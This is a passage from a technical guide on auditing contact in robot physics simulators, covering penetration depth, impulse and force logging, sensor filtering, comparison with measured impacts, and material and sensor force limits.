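for t in physics_steps:
    T = inverse(pose_B[t]) * pose_A[t]       # from A's frame to B's frame
    depth[t] = 0
    for p in points:
        s = signed_distance(mesh_B, T * p)
        if s < 0:                            # p lies inside B
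            depth[t] = max(depth[t], -s)
```

Take a rounded fingertip with a radius of 8 mm pressing on the side of a 40 mm wooden cube. The centre of the cube is at (500, 0, 20) mm, and the cube is turned 90 degrees about the vertical. The fingertip's centre is at (473, 0, 20) mm, and it presses in the direction of the first coordinate. Three samples on the tip lie at different angles from that direction:

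| Sample | In the finger's frame (mm) | In the cube's frame (mm) | Signed distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (8.00, 0, 0) | (0, 19.00, 0) | −1.00 |
| 30° | (6.93, 4.00, 0) | (4.00, 20.07, 0) | +0.07 |
| 60° | (4.00, 6.93, 0) | (6.93, 23.00, 0) | +3.00 |

The cube's side is 20 mm from its centre, so the first sample is 1 mm inside, the other two are outside, and the measured depth is 1 mm. If the closest sample had been at 15 degrees, about 2 mm away along the surface, the measured depth would have been 0.73 mm.

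Sampling can only underestimate this depth. The error is at most the distance from the deepest surface point to the nearest sample, because moving a point cannot change its signed distance by more than the distance moved. On a smooth tip of radius $R$, the error is much smaller, about $r^2/2R$ for a sample at distance $r$ from the deepest point. For the 8 mm tip with a sample 1 mm away, this is about 0.06 mm. At a sharp corner the error can approach the full distance, so the samples should include the mesh's corners and points along its edges.

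An auditor should also repeat the calculation with the two bodies swapped. If a narrow pin enters the flat face of a block between two samples on the block, none of the block's samples lie inside the pin, but the samples on the pin's tip lie inside the block.

Halving the spacing between sample points quadruples the number of distance queries. A square finger pad with 20 mm sides needs about 400 points at 1 mm spacing, so two pads and one object require about 8 million queries over a 20-second rollout with 2 ms steps. Checking first whether the bodies' bounding boxes overlap lets the audit skip these queries in most steps where the bodies are far apart.

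Each query takes much less computation with a precomputed grid of signed distances, which Newton's documentation recommends for detailed meshes, but the grid's resolution limits the accuracy. With 64 cells along a 100 mm object, each cell is about 1.6 mm wide, which is too coarse for a wall 2 mm thick. Users can restrict the grid to a thin layer around the surface to save memory, but a layer reaching only 5 mm inward would not cover a 20 mm overlap.

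The minus sign depends on the mesh having a clear inside and outside. It is most reliable on watertight meshes, in which exactly two triangles share every edge. Drawn meshes often have holes, which can cause a point inside the mesh to be classified as outside.

### Where the numbers mislead

A collision shape can fill a hollow in the object it represents. If MuJoCo replaces a mug with its convex hull, the solver treats a spoon inside the mug as embedded in solid material. The contact list then shows a deep overlap, while a calculation on the drawn mesh shows none. Abuelsamen illustrates a less obvious version of this fault, in which the hull keeps a fingertip out of a hollow that it could enter on the real object. The log then shows no deep overlap because the contact happened in the wrong place. MuJoCo's viewer can display the hulls, which makes the fault easy to spot. The same fault can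 occur in Newton, whose mesh simplification function uses convex hulls by default.

**Visual meshes can overlap when collision shapes do not.** Recomputing depth from the collision shapes checks the engine's number, while recomputing it from detailed meshes in the part's design files shows whether the real parts would have fitted. The log should therefore record which meshes were used. The grasping method D-Grasp, for example, recorded no penetration inside its simulator and took its published overlap volume from detailed meshes.

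**The engine never checks some pairs of shapes.** Genesis World skips pairs on directly connected parts of a robot, pairs the user has excluded, pairs that cannot move, and pairs of sleeping bodies. Newton has similar filters. Abuelsamen found that the code of PianoMime, a method for playing the piano with two robot hands, includes a setting that turns off collisions between the hands. With that setting, the hands could pass through each other without leaving any contact in the log. Recomputing the depth would reveal this, but it would also flag neighbouring links that overlap at every joint by design. A baseline rollout, in which the robot performs a simple trusted motion, helps identify these intended overlaps.

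**Thin walls limit the measured depth.** Signed distance is measured to the nearest surface, so no point inside a 2 mm wall can have a measured depth of more than 1 mm. A peg tip 1.9 mm into the wall has a measured depth of 0.1 mm, and a tip that has passed through has a measured depth of zero. Newton can lose the contact altogether because it discards contacts between a convex shape and the back of a mesh triangle. An auditor can detect a tip that has passed through by checking whether the line between its positions in successive steps crosses the wall.

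The definition of depth makes a large difference here. Suppose a 10 mm cube is stuck halfway through a wide 2 mm wall:

- Samples on the cube are at most 1 mm deep in the wall.
- Samples on the wall are up to 4 mm deep in the cube.
- Somebody would have to move the cube 6 mm to free it.

For two convex shapes, an engine usually estimates the distance needed to separate them, so it might report 6 mm where a sampled calculation reports 1 mm, without either value being wrong.

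**One point can represent a broad contact.** If a block tilts so that one edge is 2 mm inside the table and the opposite edge just touches it, the maximum depth is 2 mm, but the average over its four bottom corners is 1 mm. Engines select contact points differently. For non-convex meshes, Genesis keeps the deepest penetration that its sampling finds. Newton reduces large sets of contacts to a few representative ones, selected partly by depth. When there are several contacts, Coal, a collision library documented in ROS's *Struct Contact*, returns the nearest points of the deepest one. An average over listed contacts therefore depends on both the overlap and which contacts the engine selects.

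**A log with one entry per action can miss brief events.** If each policy action spans 25 physics steps, an overlap that lasts a single step has a 1 in 25 chance of being logged. If a rollout has ten such overlaps, the log will miss all of them about two times in three. An evaluator can catch them by reading the contact list after every physics step and saving at least the greatest depth since the last action. Newton users sometimes run collision detection only once per frame to save time, in which case reading the stored contacts more often adds no information.

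Contacts can also go missing because the list is full. MuJoCo issues a warning when this happens, and the auditor should save the warning with the rollout.

Comparing three depths for the same moment often narrows down the cause:

| Engine | Recomputed on collision shapes | Recomputed on design meshes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 0 | 0 | False contact from collision detection |
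| 0 | 5 mm | 5 mm | Disabled pair or missing contact |
| 10 mm | 10 mm | 0 | Collision shape fills a hollow |
| 0 | 0 | 3 mm | Collision shape is smaller than the part |

The cans that PhysX threw out of the basket in RoboTwin would belong in the first row.

### Turning a trace into statistics

A rollout produces a long series of penetration depths for each pair of bodies, which a report must summarize in a few numbers. In the definitions below, $d_t$ is the greatest depth between two bodies at physics step $t$.

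**Maximum depth** is the largest $d_t$ in the rollout. **Mean depth** is the average of $d_t$, either over all steps or only over steps with an overlap, and the report must state which. **Time above a limit** is the number of steps in which $d_t$ exceeds a chosen limit, multiplied by the step length. **Relative depth** is the maximum depth divided by the clearance, which is the gap on each side of the part when it is centred.

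**Overlap volume** is the volume of the region inside both bodies. An auditor can estimate it by laying a grid of small cubes over the region and counting those whose centres are inside both bodies. With 0.5 mm cubes, a count of 1,440 gives 180 cubic millimetres. Unlike sampled depth, overlap volume keeps growing when a large part of a body is inside a thin wall.

These statistics can rank the same rollouts in opposite ways. Consider two invented rollouts in which a robot inserts a square peg. In the first, called the knock, a corner of a loose peg strikes the socket wall point-first. The clearance is 5 mm. In the second, the press, a tighter peg with 0.5 mm of clearance lies flat against the wall, touching it over an area of 10 by 20 mm. The depths over ten steps of 2 ms are:

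| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock (mm) | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press (mm) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

They lead to these results:

| Statistic | Knock | Press | Worse rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 4.0 mm | 0.9 mm | Knock |
| Mean depth, all steps | 0.64 mm | 0.78 mm | Press |
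| Mean depth, steps with overlap | 2.1 mm | 0.87 mm | Knock |
| Time above 1 mm | 4 ms | 0 ms | Knock |
| Time above 0.5 mm | 4 ms | 18 ms | Press |
| Largest overlap volume | 55 mm³ | 180 mm³ | Press |
| Relative depth | 0.8 | 1.8 | Press |

Maximum depth is more useful for finding hard impacts and collision faults than for checking whether an insertion depended on overlap. An auditor who looks only at maximum depth would investigate the knock and ignore the press. To check for dependence on overlap, the auditor should examine the press first, because its peg stayed 1.4 mm off centre, while a real peg with 0.5 mm of clearance cannot move more than 0.5 mm off centre.

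Abuelsamen proposes reporting the maximum depth, the mean depth and the share of frames above 2 mm over 100 simulated rollouts, along with the sampling density and the solver's depenetration settings. Abuelsamen acknowledges that the 2 mm limit is a convention from earlier work. Recordings of real human grasps in the GRAB dataset have an average penetration of 3.25 mm under the same kind of measurement, although real hands do not pass through objects. Skin deformation and errors in fitting the recorded shapes could both contribute. A 2 mm limit would also miss the press entirely, so tight assembly needs a limit based on clearance.

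An audit must measure penetration depth during the rollout itself. Abuelsamen found that robot-hand papers addressing penetration typically measure it on a reference, such as a planned grasp or a recorded human motion, before the policy has acted. The depth during the rollout can be very different. BimanGrasp, a method for planning two-handed grasps, counts a grasp as failed if its total penetration exceeds 1.5 mm, and reports 54% success in Isaac Gym. BiDexGrasp, which introduces another method, ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with lower friction and found that the success rate fell by half and penetration exceeded a centimetre. The differences in engine, friction and definition of depth could each explain part of the gap.

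### A minimum log record

For each overlap, the log should contain enough information for somebody else to find the event and calculate the depth again. The following record describes one step of the press in MuJoCo:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Body pair | `peg_side` and `socket_wall_3` |
| Time | 3.482 s, physics step 1741, positions at start of step |
| Depth | 0.90 mm, from the engine's contact list |
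| Normal | (0, 1, 0) in the world frame, from peg to socket |
| Geometry version | Checksum of both collision meshes, with scale and margin |
| Solver settings | MuJoCo 3.9.0, 2 ms step, time constant 0.02 s, damping ratio 1, impedance 0.9 to 0.95 |

The body pair should identify the individual collision shapes, because a socket may consist of a dozen convex pieces. Storing depth as a positive number avoids confusion between engines with opposite sign conventions. The geometry version matters because replacing a hull with a more accurate shape between evaluations changes the depths even if the robot moves identically.

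Most solver settings need to be recorded only once per rollout. MuJoCo's softness settings can vary between contacts, but each item in the contact list already includes them. For PhysX, the record should include the numbers of position and velocity iterations and the cap on depenetration speed.

The log should also store the poses of both bodies at every physics step, because the depth can't be recomputed without them. With ten contacts per step, a 20-second rollout produces 100,000 contact records. At 60 bytes each, that is 6 megabytes, so 1,000 rollouts need about 6 gigabytes before compression. If this is too much, an auditor can keep the greatest depth per action for the whole rollout and save complete records only for the tenth of a second before and after each unusually deep overlap.

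## Recording impulses and contact force over time

Contact force needs more care than penetration depth because, during a short impact, the logged force can depend more on the length of the physics step than on how hard the bodies collide.

### Impulse and force

Many contact solvers compute an impulse $J$ for each step. Dividing it by the step length $\Delta t$ gives the average force over that step:

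$$F = \frac{J}{\Delta t}$$

PhysX stores an impulse vector for each contact point, and users divide it by the simulation time step to get a force, according to NVIDIA's *PxContactPairPoint* page. The *Collision impulse* page for Unity, a game engine, gives the same instruction for the total impulse over all contact points between two bodies. Users can easily pick the wrong divisor. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Problems about contact sensor*, a reply first described the sensor's `time` value as the step length, then corrected this to the clock time since the simulation began. Ten seconds into a rollout with a 2 ms time step, dividing by that value would turn a 100 N force into 0.02 N.

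MuJoCo normally solves for forces and accelerations directly, so an auditor multiplies the force by the step length to get an impulse. The exception is MuJoCo's optional new integrator, which solves contacts in discrete time. Either way, one force value represents a whole step, so Parmar and colleagues define the contact force in their MuJoCo equations as an average over the time step.

### One impact, three peak forces

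Suppose a fingertip with an effective mass of 0.5 kg hits a fixed surface at 0.4 metres per second, with no motor pushing it. Its momentum is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 newton-seconds, and the contact must deliver that much impulse to stop it. If a hard-contact solver stops it in one 2 ms step, the logged force is 0.2 / 0.002 = 100 N. With a 1 ms step, the logged force for the same collision is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200 N.

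MuJoCo's default soft contact gives a much lower force, which follows from the damping formula in MuJoCo's modelling guide:

$$b = \frac{2}{d_\text{width}\cdot\text{timeconst}}$$

At first touch the depth is zero, so only the damping slows the fingertip. If the impedance is the same at every depth, it cancels out and the deceleration is $2v/\text{timeconst}$. This is 2 × 0.4 / 0.02 = 40 m/s², or 20 N for a mass of 0.5 kg. With the default impedance, which is slightly lower at the surface, the force is 19 N.

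The equation of motion also gives the rest of the pulse. Writing $T$ for the time constant and keeping the impedance constant,

$$F(t) = \frac{2mv}{T}\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)e^{-t/T}$$

The fingertip reaches its greatest depth, 2.9 mm, after 20 ms. The force lasts for 40 ms and pushes the fingertip back out at about 14% of its original speed. Because of this rebound, the total impulse is 0.23 newton-seconds, slightly more than the 0.2 needed to stop it.

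The peak is low because the contact setting is soft. With the shortest time constant that MuJoCo allows by default, which is two physics steps, the initial force is $mv/\Delta t$, the same as for hard contact. The peak is then 100 N with a 2 ms step and 200 N with a 1 ms step.

PhysX may spread an impact over several steps. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* guide explains that force should increase smoothly with penetration, because a large sudden impulse would make the simulation jitter. The 100 N figure therefore applies to an idealized hard contact, not to every impulse-based engine.

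A real impact would probably give yet another value. Robot impacts usually last several milliseconds (van Steen, Stokbroekx et al., 2024, *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation*). If the impact here lasted 5 ms and the force rose and fell like half a sine wave, the peak would be about 63 N.

Physical measurements can also give an impulse without the contact duration needed to convert it to a force. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) estimated the force of a robot striking a pendulum from the pendulum's swing. The swing gives the momentum transferred, but the researchers had to assume how long the contact lasted. Durations of 40 and 50 ms gave low forces, and the researchers think the method underestimates the force. The impulses can be compared without assuming a duration. The pendulum swung 10.3 degrees at a robot speed of 0.4 metres per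 second and 16.1 degrees at 0.6, so the impulse rose by a factor of about 1.56 while the speed rose by a factor of 1.5.

Impulse and change of velocity therefore remain usable for impacts across step lengths and contact settings, while peak force, rise time and duration are comparable only between rollouts with the same step length and softness. In a steady press, such as a finger holding 10 N against a wall, the recorded force is 10 N at any step length, but halving the step length halves the impulse per step.

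An impulse also includes the contribution of the motor's force during the contact. A motor force of 10 N adds only 0.02 newton-seconds over a 2 ms impact, but 0.4 newton-seconds over 40 ms, which is twice the fingertip's original momentum. An auditor comparing impacts should subtract the motor's contribution.

### How a squeeze disappears from the log

A simulator can give the force at each contact point, the total force between two bodies, or the net force on one body from everything touching it. The last two are vector sums, so opposing forces cancel.

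Suppose two fingers squeeze a 200-gram block from opposite sides with 50 N each. The normal forces on the block are +50 N and −50 N, which sum to zero, and friction supports the block's weight of 2 N. A log of the net contact force on the block therefore shows 0 N if it excludes friction and 2 N if it includes it. It would show the same values if each finger squeezed with 500 N.

The squeeze is visible in the force on each finger, or in the forces between the block and each finger. If $f_i$ are the separate force vectors on the block, the opposed part of the load is

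$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\sum_i |f_i| - \Bigl|\sum_i f_i\Bigr|\Bigr)$$

For the two normal forces, this gives (100 − 0) / 2 = 50 N. A single finger pushing a free block with 50 N gives zero, because no other force opposes the push.

In Isaac Lab, `net_forces_w` holds the net contact force, and `force_matrix_w` holds the force from each contact partner but stays empty unless the user names the partners. By default, the sensor combines contacts with all bodies into the net force, according to Isaac Lab's source code for *contact_sensor_cfg*. Newton also offers a matrix with a column for each partner, but it fills unused columns with zeros. A logger must not count these zeros as contacts with zero force.

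Even the summed normal force between two bodies can be zero while they press hard on each other. If a peg jams in a socket and opposite walls each press on it with 40 N, the two forces cancel in the sum because both walls belong to the same body. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, each wall can also resist the peg's motion with 10 N, so the robot has to push with 20 N to keep the peg moving. Only the forces at individual contact points, or separate totals for each wall, show the 40 N.

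Keeping a single contact point can also mislead. The contact sensor in mujocolab, robot-learning software built on MuJoCo, can return the closest contact, the strongest one or a combined net force. By default it keeps one representative contact for each tracked body or shape. If a flat finger pad presses with 50 N spread evenly over four points, the strongest contact shows only 12.5 N. MotrixSim's *Touch Sensor* page describes another simulator's sensor, which sums the magnitudes of all normal forces regardless of direction. If it covered the whole squeezed block, it would read 100 N.

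### Separating normal force from friction

The normal force pushes two bodies apart, and friction acts along the surface. With a force vector $f$ and a contact normal $n$ of length 1, the two parts are

$$f_n = f\cdot n \qquad\qquad f_t = f - f_n\,n$$

For each contact point, PhysX supplies a normal that points from the second shape to the first. The auditor needs this normal because the impulse vector may point in a different direction, according to a reply in the *Problems about contact sensor* thread. Isaac Lab's `net_forces_w` and `force_matrix_w` contain only normal forces. Friction is in `friction_forces_w`, which users must enable separately. Both `friction_forces_w` and `force_matrix_w` require users to name the contact partners.

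A log should record both the normal and friction components of the contact force. The normal force shows how hard the surfaces press together, and the ratio of friction to normal force shows how close the contact is to slipping. Because the two components are at right angles, the magnitude of the total force is the square root of the sum of their squares. A normal force of 50 N with 25 N of friction gives a total of about 56 N, not 75 N.

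### Comparing the trace with a real force sensor

A force/torque sensor measures forces along three axes and torques about them. On a robot arm it usually sits at the wrist, between the arm and the tool. Its readings can differ from the simulated contact force even if the simulated physics is exact.

In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded readings from their force sensor 90 times a second, or about once every 11 ms. If each reading captured only the force at that instant, the recording would miss a 2 ms spike about four times out of five.

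**Low-pass filtering.** Sensors and their software often smooth the signal to remove noise. For a simple first-order filter with cut-off frequency $f_c$, a rectangular pulse of height $F$ and duration $D$ comes out with a peak of

$$F_\text{out} = F\,\bigl(1-e^{-D/\tau}\bigr), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{2\pi f_c}$$

A 20 Hz cut-off gives $\tau$ = 8 ms and reduces the 100 N spike to 22 N. For pulses much shorter than $\tau$, the output peak is close to $J/\tau$, so it depends on the impulse and hardly at all on the step. The next table shows the filtered peaks for the three versions of the fingertip impact, along with the average force over one 50 ms policy action that contains the whole impact.

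| Contact setting | Highest force | After a 20 Hz filter | Average over one action | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 2 ms step | 100 N | 22 N | 4.0 N | 0.20 N·s |
| Hard, 1 ms step | 200 N | 24 N | 4.0 N | 0.20 N·s |
| MuJoCo default | 20 N | 9 N | 4.5 N | 0.23 N·s |

As with depth, a log that records the force only at the end of each action would usually miss the two hard impacts. The log should instead save the largest force and the summed impulse for every action. Isaac Lab's sensor can store past readings, but its history length is zero by default, so it keeps only the current reading. NVIDIA's example for robot feet stores six readings. With 25 physics steps per action, the buffer needs at least 25 entries and an update at every step.

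A wrist sensor measures the force passing between the arm and the tool, which differs from the contact force when the tool accelerates. Suppose that 0.3 kg of the 0.5 kg in the fingertip example is on the tool side of the sensor and 0.2 kg is on the arm side. During the 2 ms impact, both parts decelerate at 200 m/s². The contact force is 100 N, but the sensor measures only the 40 N needed to stop the mass on the arm side. In free motion the reading is too high, because accelerating the 0.3 kg tool at 5 m/s² produces a reading of 1.5 N with no contact.

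The simulated force reading should come from the same place on the robot as the real one. Isaac Sim's `get_measured_joint_forces` function reports the force through a joint, which users in the forum thread *Relationship between Contact Sensor and 6AF sensor* contrast with the contact sensor's output. For a pressure pad on a foot, NVIDIA offers a region filter that ignores contacts elsewhere on the leg. *Brace Yourself* (Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested a humanoid with a force sensor at the wrist of its working arm. That sensor could not measure the force on the opposite hand, which braced the robot against a surface.

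Some robots have no force sensor, so their software estimates force from how far the joints lag behind their commands. Cha and colleagues checked such estimates against a real sensor for forces up to 20 N. A simple spring model had a typical error of 3.5 N, which a learned correction reduced to 0.25 N. The 0.25 N figure may be optimistic because neighbouring samples from one recording could appear in both the training and test data. Loads carried by the finger's structure can also change with little effect on the joints, so a reference trace built from these estimates may miss them.

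Simulators can imitate sensor faults too. Genesis' *Contact sensors* page lists settings for delay, noise, bias and resolution. Genesis World's force sensor also limits each axis to a set range, so it records any spike beyond that range as the limit value. These options make a policy's observations more realistic, but an audit should save the unprocessed solver force. To compare that force with hardware measurements, an auditor can apply the real sensor's filter and sampling rate to a copy.

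### Simulated impacts against measured ones

Most experiments that compare simulated and real impacts examine motion, which is easier to measure than contact force. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared simulations with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The researchers started each simulation from the cube's recorded state and tuned friction, stiffness and damping in each simulator to match the recordings as closely as possible.

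| Simulator | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 ± 8.2 | 16.5° ± 20.0° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 ± 8.9 | 16.5° ± 20.2° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 ± 10.8 | 21.7° ± 21.4° | 0.22 |

The rotation errors vary so much because some simulated cubes slid where the real one bounced onto another face. A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, half the value that worked best in Bullet. A parameter tuned to match motion can evidently compensate for other errors, so accurate motion doesn't guarantee realistic friction forces.

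Acosta and colleagues also examined 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They fed the recorded motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated motion with the recorded motion over 50 ms around each landing. Both simulators reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well, including how quickly its speed changed. The simulators did worse when the robot landed on the backs of its feet and twisted, possibly because simulated contact points cannot resist twisting the way a real patch of rubber does.

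The match was good over a wide range of contact parameters, and MuJoCo's error hardly changed with stiffness. The researchers see this as an advantage because users need not identify the parameters precisely. It is a drawback for auditing force, because many different force profiles could be consistent with nearly the same motion. In the cube tests, MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than the other simulators. The study did not measure contact force, so it cannot show which simulator's peak force was closest to reality.

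van Steen and colleagues tested whether AGX Dynamics, an industrial simulator that resolves an impact within one step, predicts the speed of a robot arm after a collision. Vibrations made the real speed hard to read directly. They therefore gave the controller a target speed for after the impact, ranging from 80% to 120% of the simulated prediction, and recorded how much it had to correct the arm. The target that needed no net correction was their estimate of the true speed. They ran 450 trials with three objects weighing 0.6 to 2.2 kg, in which one arm hit and pushed an object or two arms grabbed it.

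The simulated speed was off by 3.1% on average for pushing and 4.0% for grabbing, with a worst case of 11%. The error in impulse can be larger, because impulse depends on the change in speed. In one pushing test, the arm slowed from 0.7 to 0.534 metres per second, and the simulation overestimated the final speed by 1.8%, so it underestimated the change in speed, and therefore the impulse, by about 6%. The results support using impulse from this kind of engine if the robot model is right. When the researchers used the motors' full inertia instead of the lower value that the arm's control software produces, the average error for pushing rose to 5.8%.

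Studies that compare force directly are much smaller. Cha and colleagues sent the same three-tap command to a robot finger in MuJoCo and on hardware, with matching starting positions, controller gains and effort limits. The real finger tapped a flat surface fitted with a force sensor. The simulated and measured forces had a root-mean-square difference of 5.3 N, which is large for a hand whose force data span 0 to 20 N. However, the test covered only one finger and one sequence, and the error could come from the contact model, the motors or flexible parts.

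A root-mean-square (RMS) difference also combines errors in size and timing. If a 20 N pulse lasting 50 ms arrives 10 ms late in the simulation but is otherwise perfect, the RMS difference over the 60 ms that contain both pulses is 11.5 N. Filtering both traces the same way and then comparing peak, impulse and duration separately is more informative.

For slow pushes, plotting force against depth avoids the timing problem. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) compares force-depth curves from a robot pushing on a soft medical manikin with curves from the same motions in simulation. The curves for the forearm and abdomen match, but the researchers calibrated the simulation with these measurements, so their agreement is not an independent test. The researchers did not measure how the surface recovered after the push, and the simulated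 upper arm uses the forearm's settings.

*ViTacLab* (2026) presents a simulator for touch sensors. Compared with a model that uses only penetration, its method reduced the normal-force error from 2.31 to 0.42 N and the friction error from 1.85 to 0.53 N. The friction test used a real sensor sliding under controlled conditions, whereas the reference for normal force was a standard formula for elastic contact. The method also makes its detailed pressure map add up to the total from PhysX, so any error in that total would carry over to the map.

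### What to log for each contact event

A useful force log divides the rollout into contact events. An event should start when the force between two bodies rises above a small limit, such as 0.1 N. Entering the contact list is not enough, because PhysX with default settings generates contacts for shapes up to 4 cm apart. If contact breaks only briefly, such as for less than 10 ms, the auditor can treat both parts as one event, provided that the log includes this rule.

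Suppose a fingertip hits a wall, bounces once and then presses with 10 N. The normal force over the first six 2 ms steps is 20, 60, 40, 0, 12 and 8 N. It then stays at 10 N for 94 steps before the finger withdraws.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Largest force in any physics step | 60 N |
| Impulse | Sum of force times step length | 2.16 N·s |
| Duration | Time from start to end of the event | 200 ms |
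| Rise time | Time from the start to the end of the peak step | 4 ms |
| Steady level | Median force after the first 0.1 s | 10 N |
| Chatter | Number of times contact breaks and returns | 1 |

Most of the impulse here comes from the long press. If the motor pushed with a steady 10 N throughout, subtracting that force from the first six steps leaves 0.16 newton-seconds for the impact itself. The log should record this figure separately, because a gentle press lasting several seconds would otherwise look worse than a hard knock.

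Before recording a steady force level, an auditor needs to test whether the force was steady. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues count contact as stable after 0.1 seconds without a break. In their hardware tests with stepped target forces, they also require the force's standard deviation to stay below 2 N or 15% of the average force, whichever is larger. An auditor could combine the two rules and leave the field empty if an event fails them.

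Some chatter is physically real. When the arm tested by van Steen and colleagues hit an object, it briefly lost contact and made several small bounces before the two moved together. The chatter count is therefore most informative when compared with a baseline rollout or a hardware trace of the same motion.

The auditor should calculate these values for the normal force and record friction as a separate trace. In addition to the solver settings already in the depth log, the auditor should record any filter used and the unfiltered force at every physics step for the first 100 ms of each event. The unfiltered values let others recalculate the peak with a different filter, and at 500 steps per second there are only 50 of them per trace.

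## Comparing simulated forces with material, sensor and injury limits

Whether a logged force of 60 N matters depends on what the robot pressed and how. A 60 N force leaves no mark on a pine board when applied through a flat rubber pad, but dents the board when applied through the corner of a steel peg. Against a person's face, 60 N is close to the limit in the robot safety rules.

### Force and contact area

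Materials fail under stress, which is force divided by the area that carries it. One newton per square millimetre is one megapascal (MPa). The same 50 N gives very different stresses:

| Contact | Area | Average pressure | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat finger pad, 20 by 20 mm | 400 mm² | 0.125 MPa | Packaging foam that crushes at 0.1 MPa |
| Edge, 20 by 0.5 mm | 10 mm² | 5 MPa | White pine across the grain (about 3 MPa) |
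| Blunted corner | 1 mm² | 50 MPa | ABS plastic (about 40 MPa) |

The simulator usually outputs the contact force but not the contact area. A contact point has no area, and the spread of several points depends as much on the collision mesh as on the shape of the real part. The auditor has to take the area from the real part's drawing, including the radius of any edge that makes contact.

For curved surfaces the area grows with the load. Heinrich Hertz worked out in the 1880s how two elastic bodies flatten against each other. For a sphere of radius $R$ pressed with force $F$ onto a flat surface, the contact is a circle of radius $a$:

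$$a = \left(\frac{3FR}{4E^*}\right)^{1/3} \qquad p_0 = \frac{3F}{2\pi a^2} \qquad \delta = \frac{a^2}{R}$$

Here $p_0$ is the pressure at the centre of the circle, one and a half times the average, and $\delta$ is how far the two bodies approach each other beyond first touch. The combined stiffness $E^*$ comes from each material's Young's modulus $E$ (its resistance to stretching) and Poisson's ratio $\nu$ (how much it bulges sideways when squeezed):

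$$\frac{1}{E^*} = \frac{1-\nu_1^2}{E_1} + \frac{1-\nu_2^2}{E_2}$$

The formulas assume smooth, frictionless, elastic bodies and a contact circle much smaller than the sphere.

For example, a steel fingertip with a radius of 8 mm might press with 10 N on a thick plate of the common aluminium alloy 6061-T6. The steel has $E$ = 200 GPa and $\nu$ = 0.3. The aluminium has $E$ = 69 GPa, $\nu$ = 0.33 and a yield strength (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) of 276 MPa. Then $E^*$ is 57 GPa, the contact circle has a radius of 0.10 mm, and the central pressure is 463 MPa.

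Comparing the 463 MPa contact pressure directly with the 276 MPa yield strength would be too strict, because the surrounding metal supports the compressed spot. Under a sphere, yielding begins just below the surface when the central pressure reaches about 1.6 times the yield strength, here 442 MPa. The fingertip reaches that pressure at 8.7 N, so a 10 N press causes some permanent deformation, though too little to see. A fully developed dent needs an average pressure of about three times the yield strength, which this tip reaches only at a few thousand newtons. The auditor therefore has to decide what counts as damage. The onset of yield is a sensible limit for a bearing surface but far too strict for a cooking pot. Glass needs a different criterion because it cracks from tension at the rim of the contact circle.

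In a curved contact, central pressure grows with the cube root of force. If a shorter physics step doubles the logged peak force, as it can in a hard impact, the pressure rises by only 26%. The radius matters more. Under the same load, a tip with a 1 mm radius produces four times the pressure of one with an 8 mm radius. An auditor therefore gains more from measuring the real edge's radius than from refining the force.

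### Real indentation beside simulated depth

The same formulas show how much of a simulated overlap could be explained by a real material deforming. The table compares the steel tip with a tip of soft silicone rubber ($E$ = 1 MPa, $\nu$ = 0.5). Both tips have a radius of 8 mm and a load of 10 N. The simulated depth is the earlier result for MuJoCo's default settings and an effective mass of 0.1 kg.

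| Tip on aluminium | Central pressure | Real indentation | Simulated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 463 MPa | 0.0013 mm | 2 mm |
| Soft silicone | 0.38 MPa | 1.6 mm | 2 mm |

The default softness is about right for the silicone tip, although the contact circle is large enough to make Hertz's result approximate. For the steel tip, the simulated depth is about 1,500 times too large. Nearly all of that depth comes from contact compliance that the real parts lack, and in a tight assembly it gives the policy clearance that the hardware doesn't have.

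The conversion works only from force to depth. Solving Hertz's formula for force using the steel tip's 2 mm overlap would give about 600,000 N.

### What the sensor and the arm can take

A force sensor's measuring range is the span over which the manufacturer specifies its accuracy. Beyond it the sensor saturates, which means that the reading stops rising while the force continues to rise. Mechanical overload is a much higher load, at which the sensor itself may suffer permanent damage. ATI's data sheet for the Gamma, a common wrist sensor, gives these values for its largest standard calibration:

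| Load | Measuring range | Overload, one axis at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways force | 130 N | 1,200 N |
| Force along the axis | 400 N | 4,100 N |
| Torque about a sideways axis | 10 N·m | 79 N·m |

A simulated sideways peak of 300 N would saturate this sensor without breaking it. However, the sensor often reaches its torque limit before its force limit. At the end of a 150 mm tool, a sideways force of 67 N already produces 10 N·m, and about 530 N reaches the overload torque. An audit that checks only the three force components would miss this. Loads in several directions at once also lower the overload limits.

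A real robot arm may stop at forces well below those that cause damage. Franka's control library takes two thresholds for the external force that it estimates from the joints. Above the lower threshold it reports a contact, and above the upper one it reports a collision and stops the arm. Franka's sample programs use values of 10 to 20 N, which users can raise. A 60 N press that the workpiece would survive could therefore end a real trial immediately, so the auditor should compare the simulated force trace with the thresholds planned for the real robot. Motor torque limits in the simulator do not cap impact forces, because the moving arm's momentum also contributes to them.

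### Limits for contact with people

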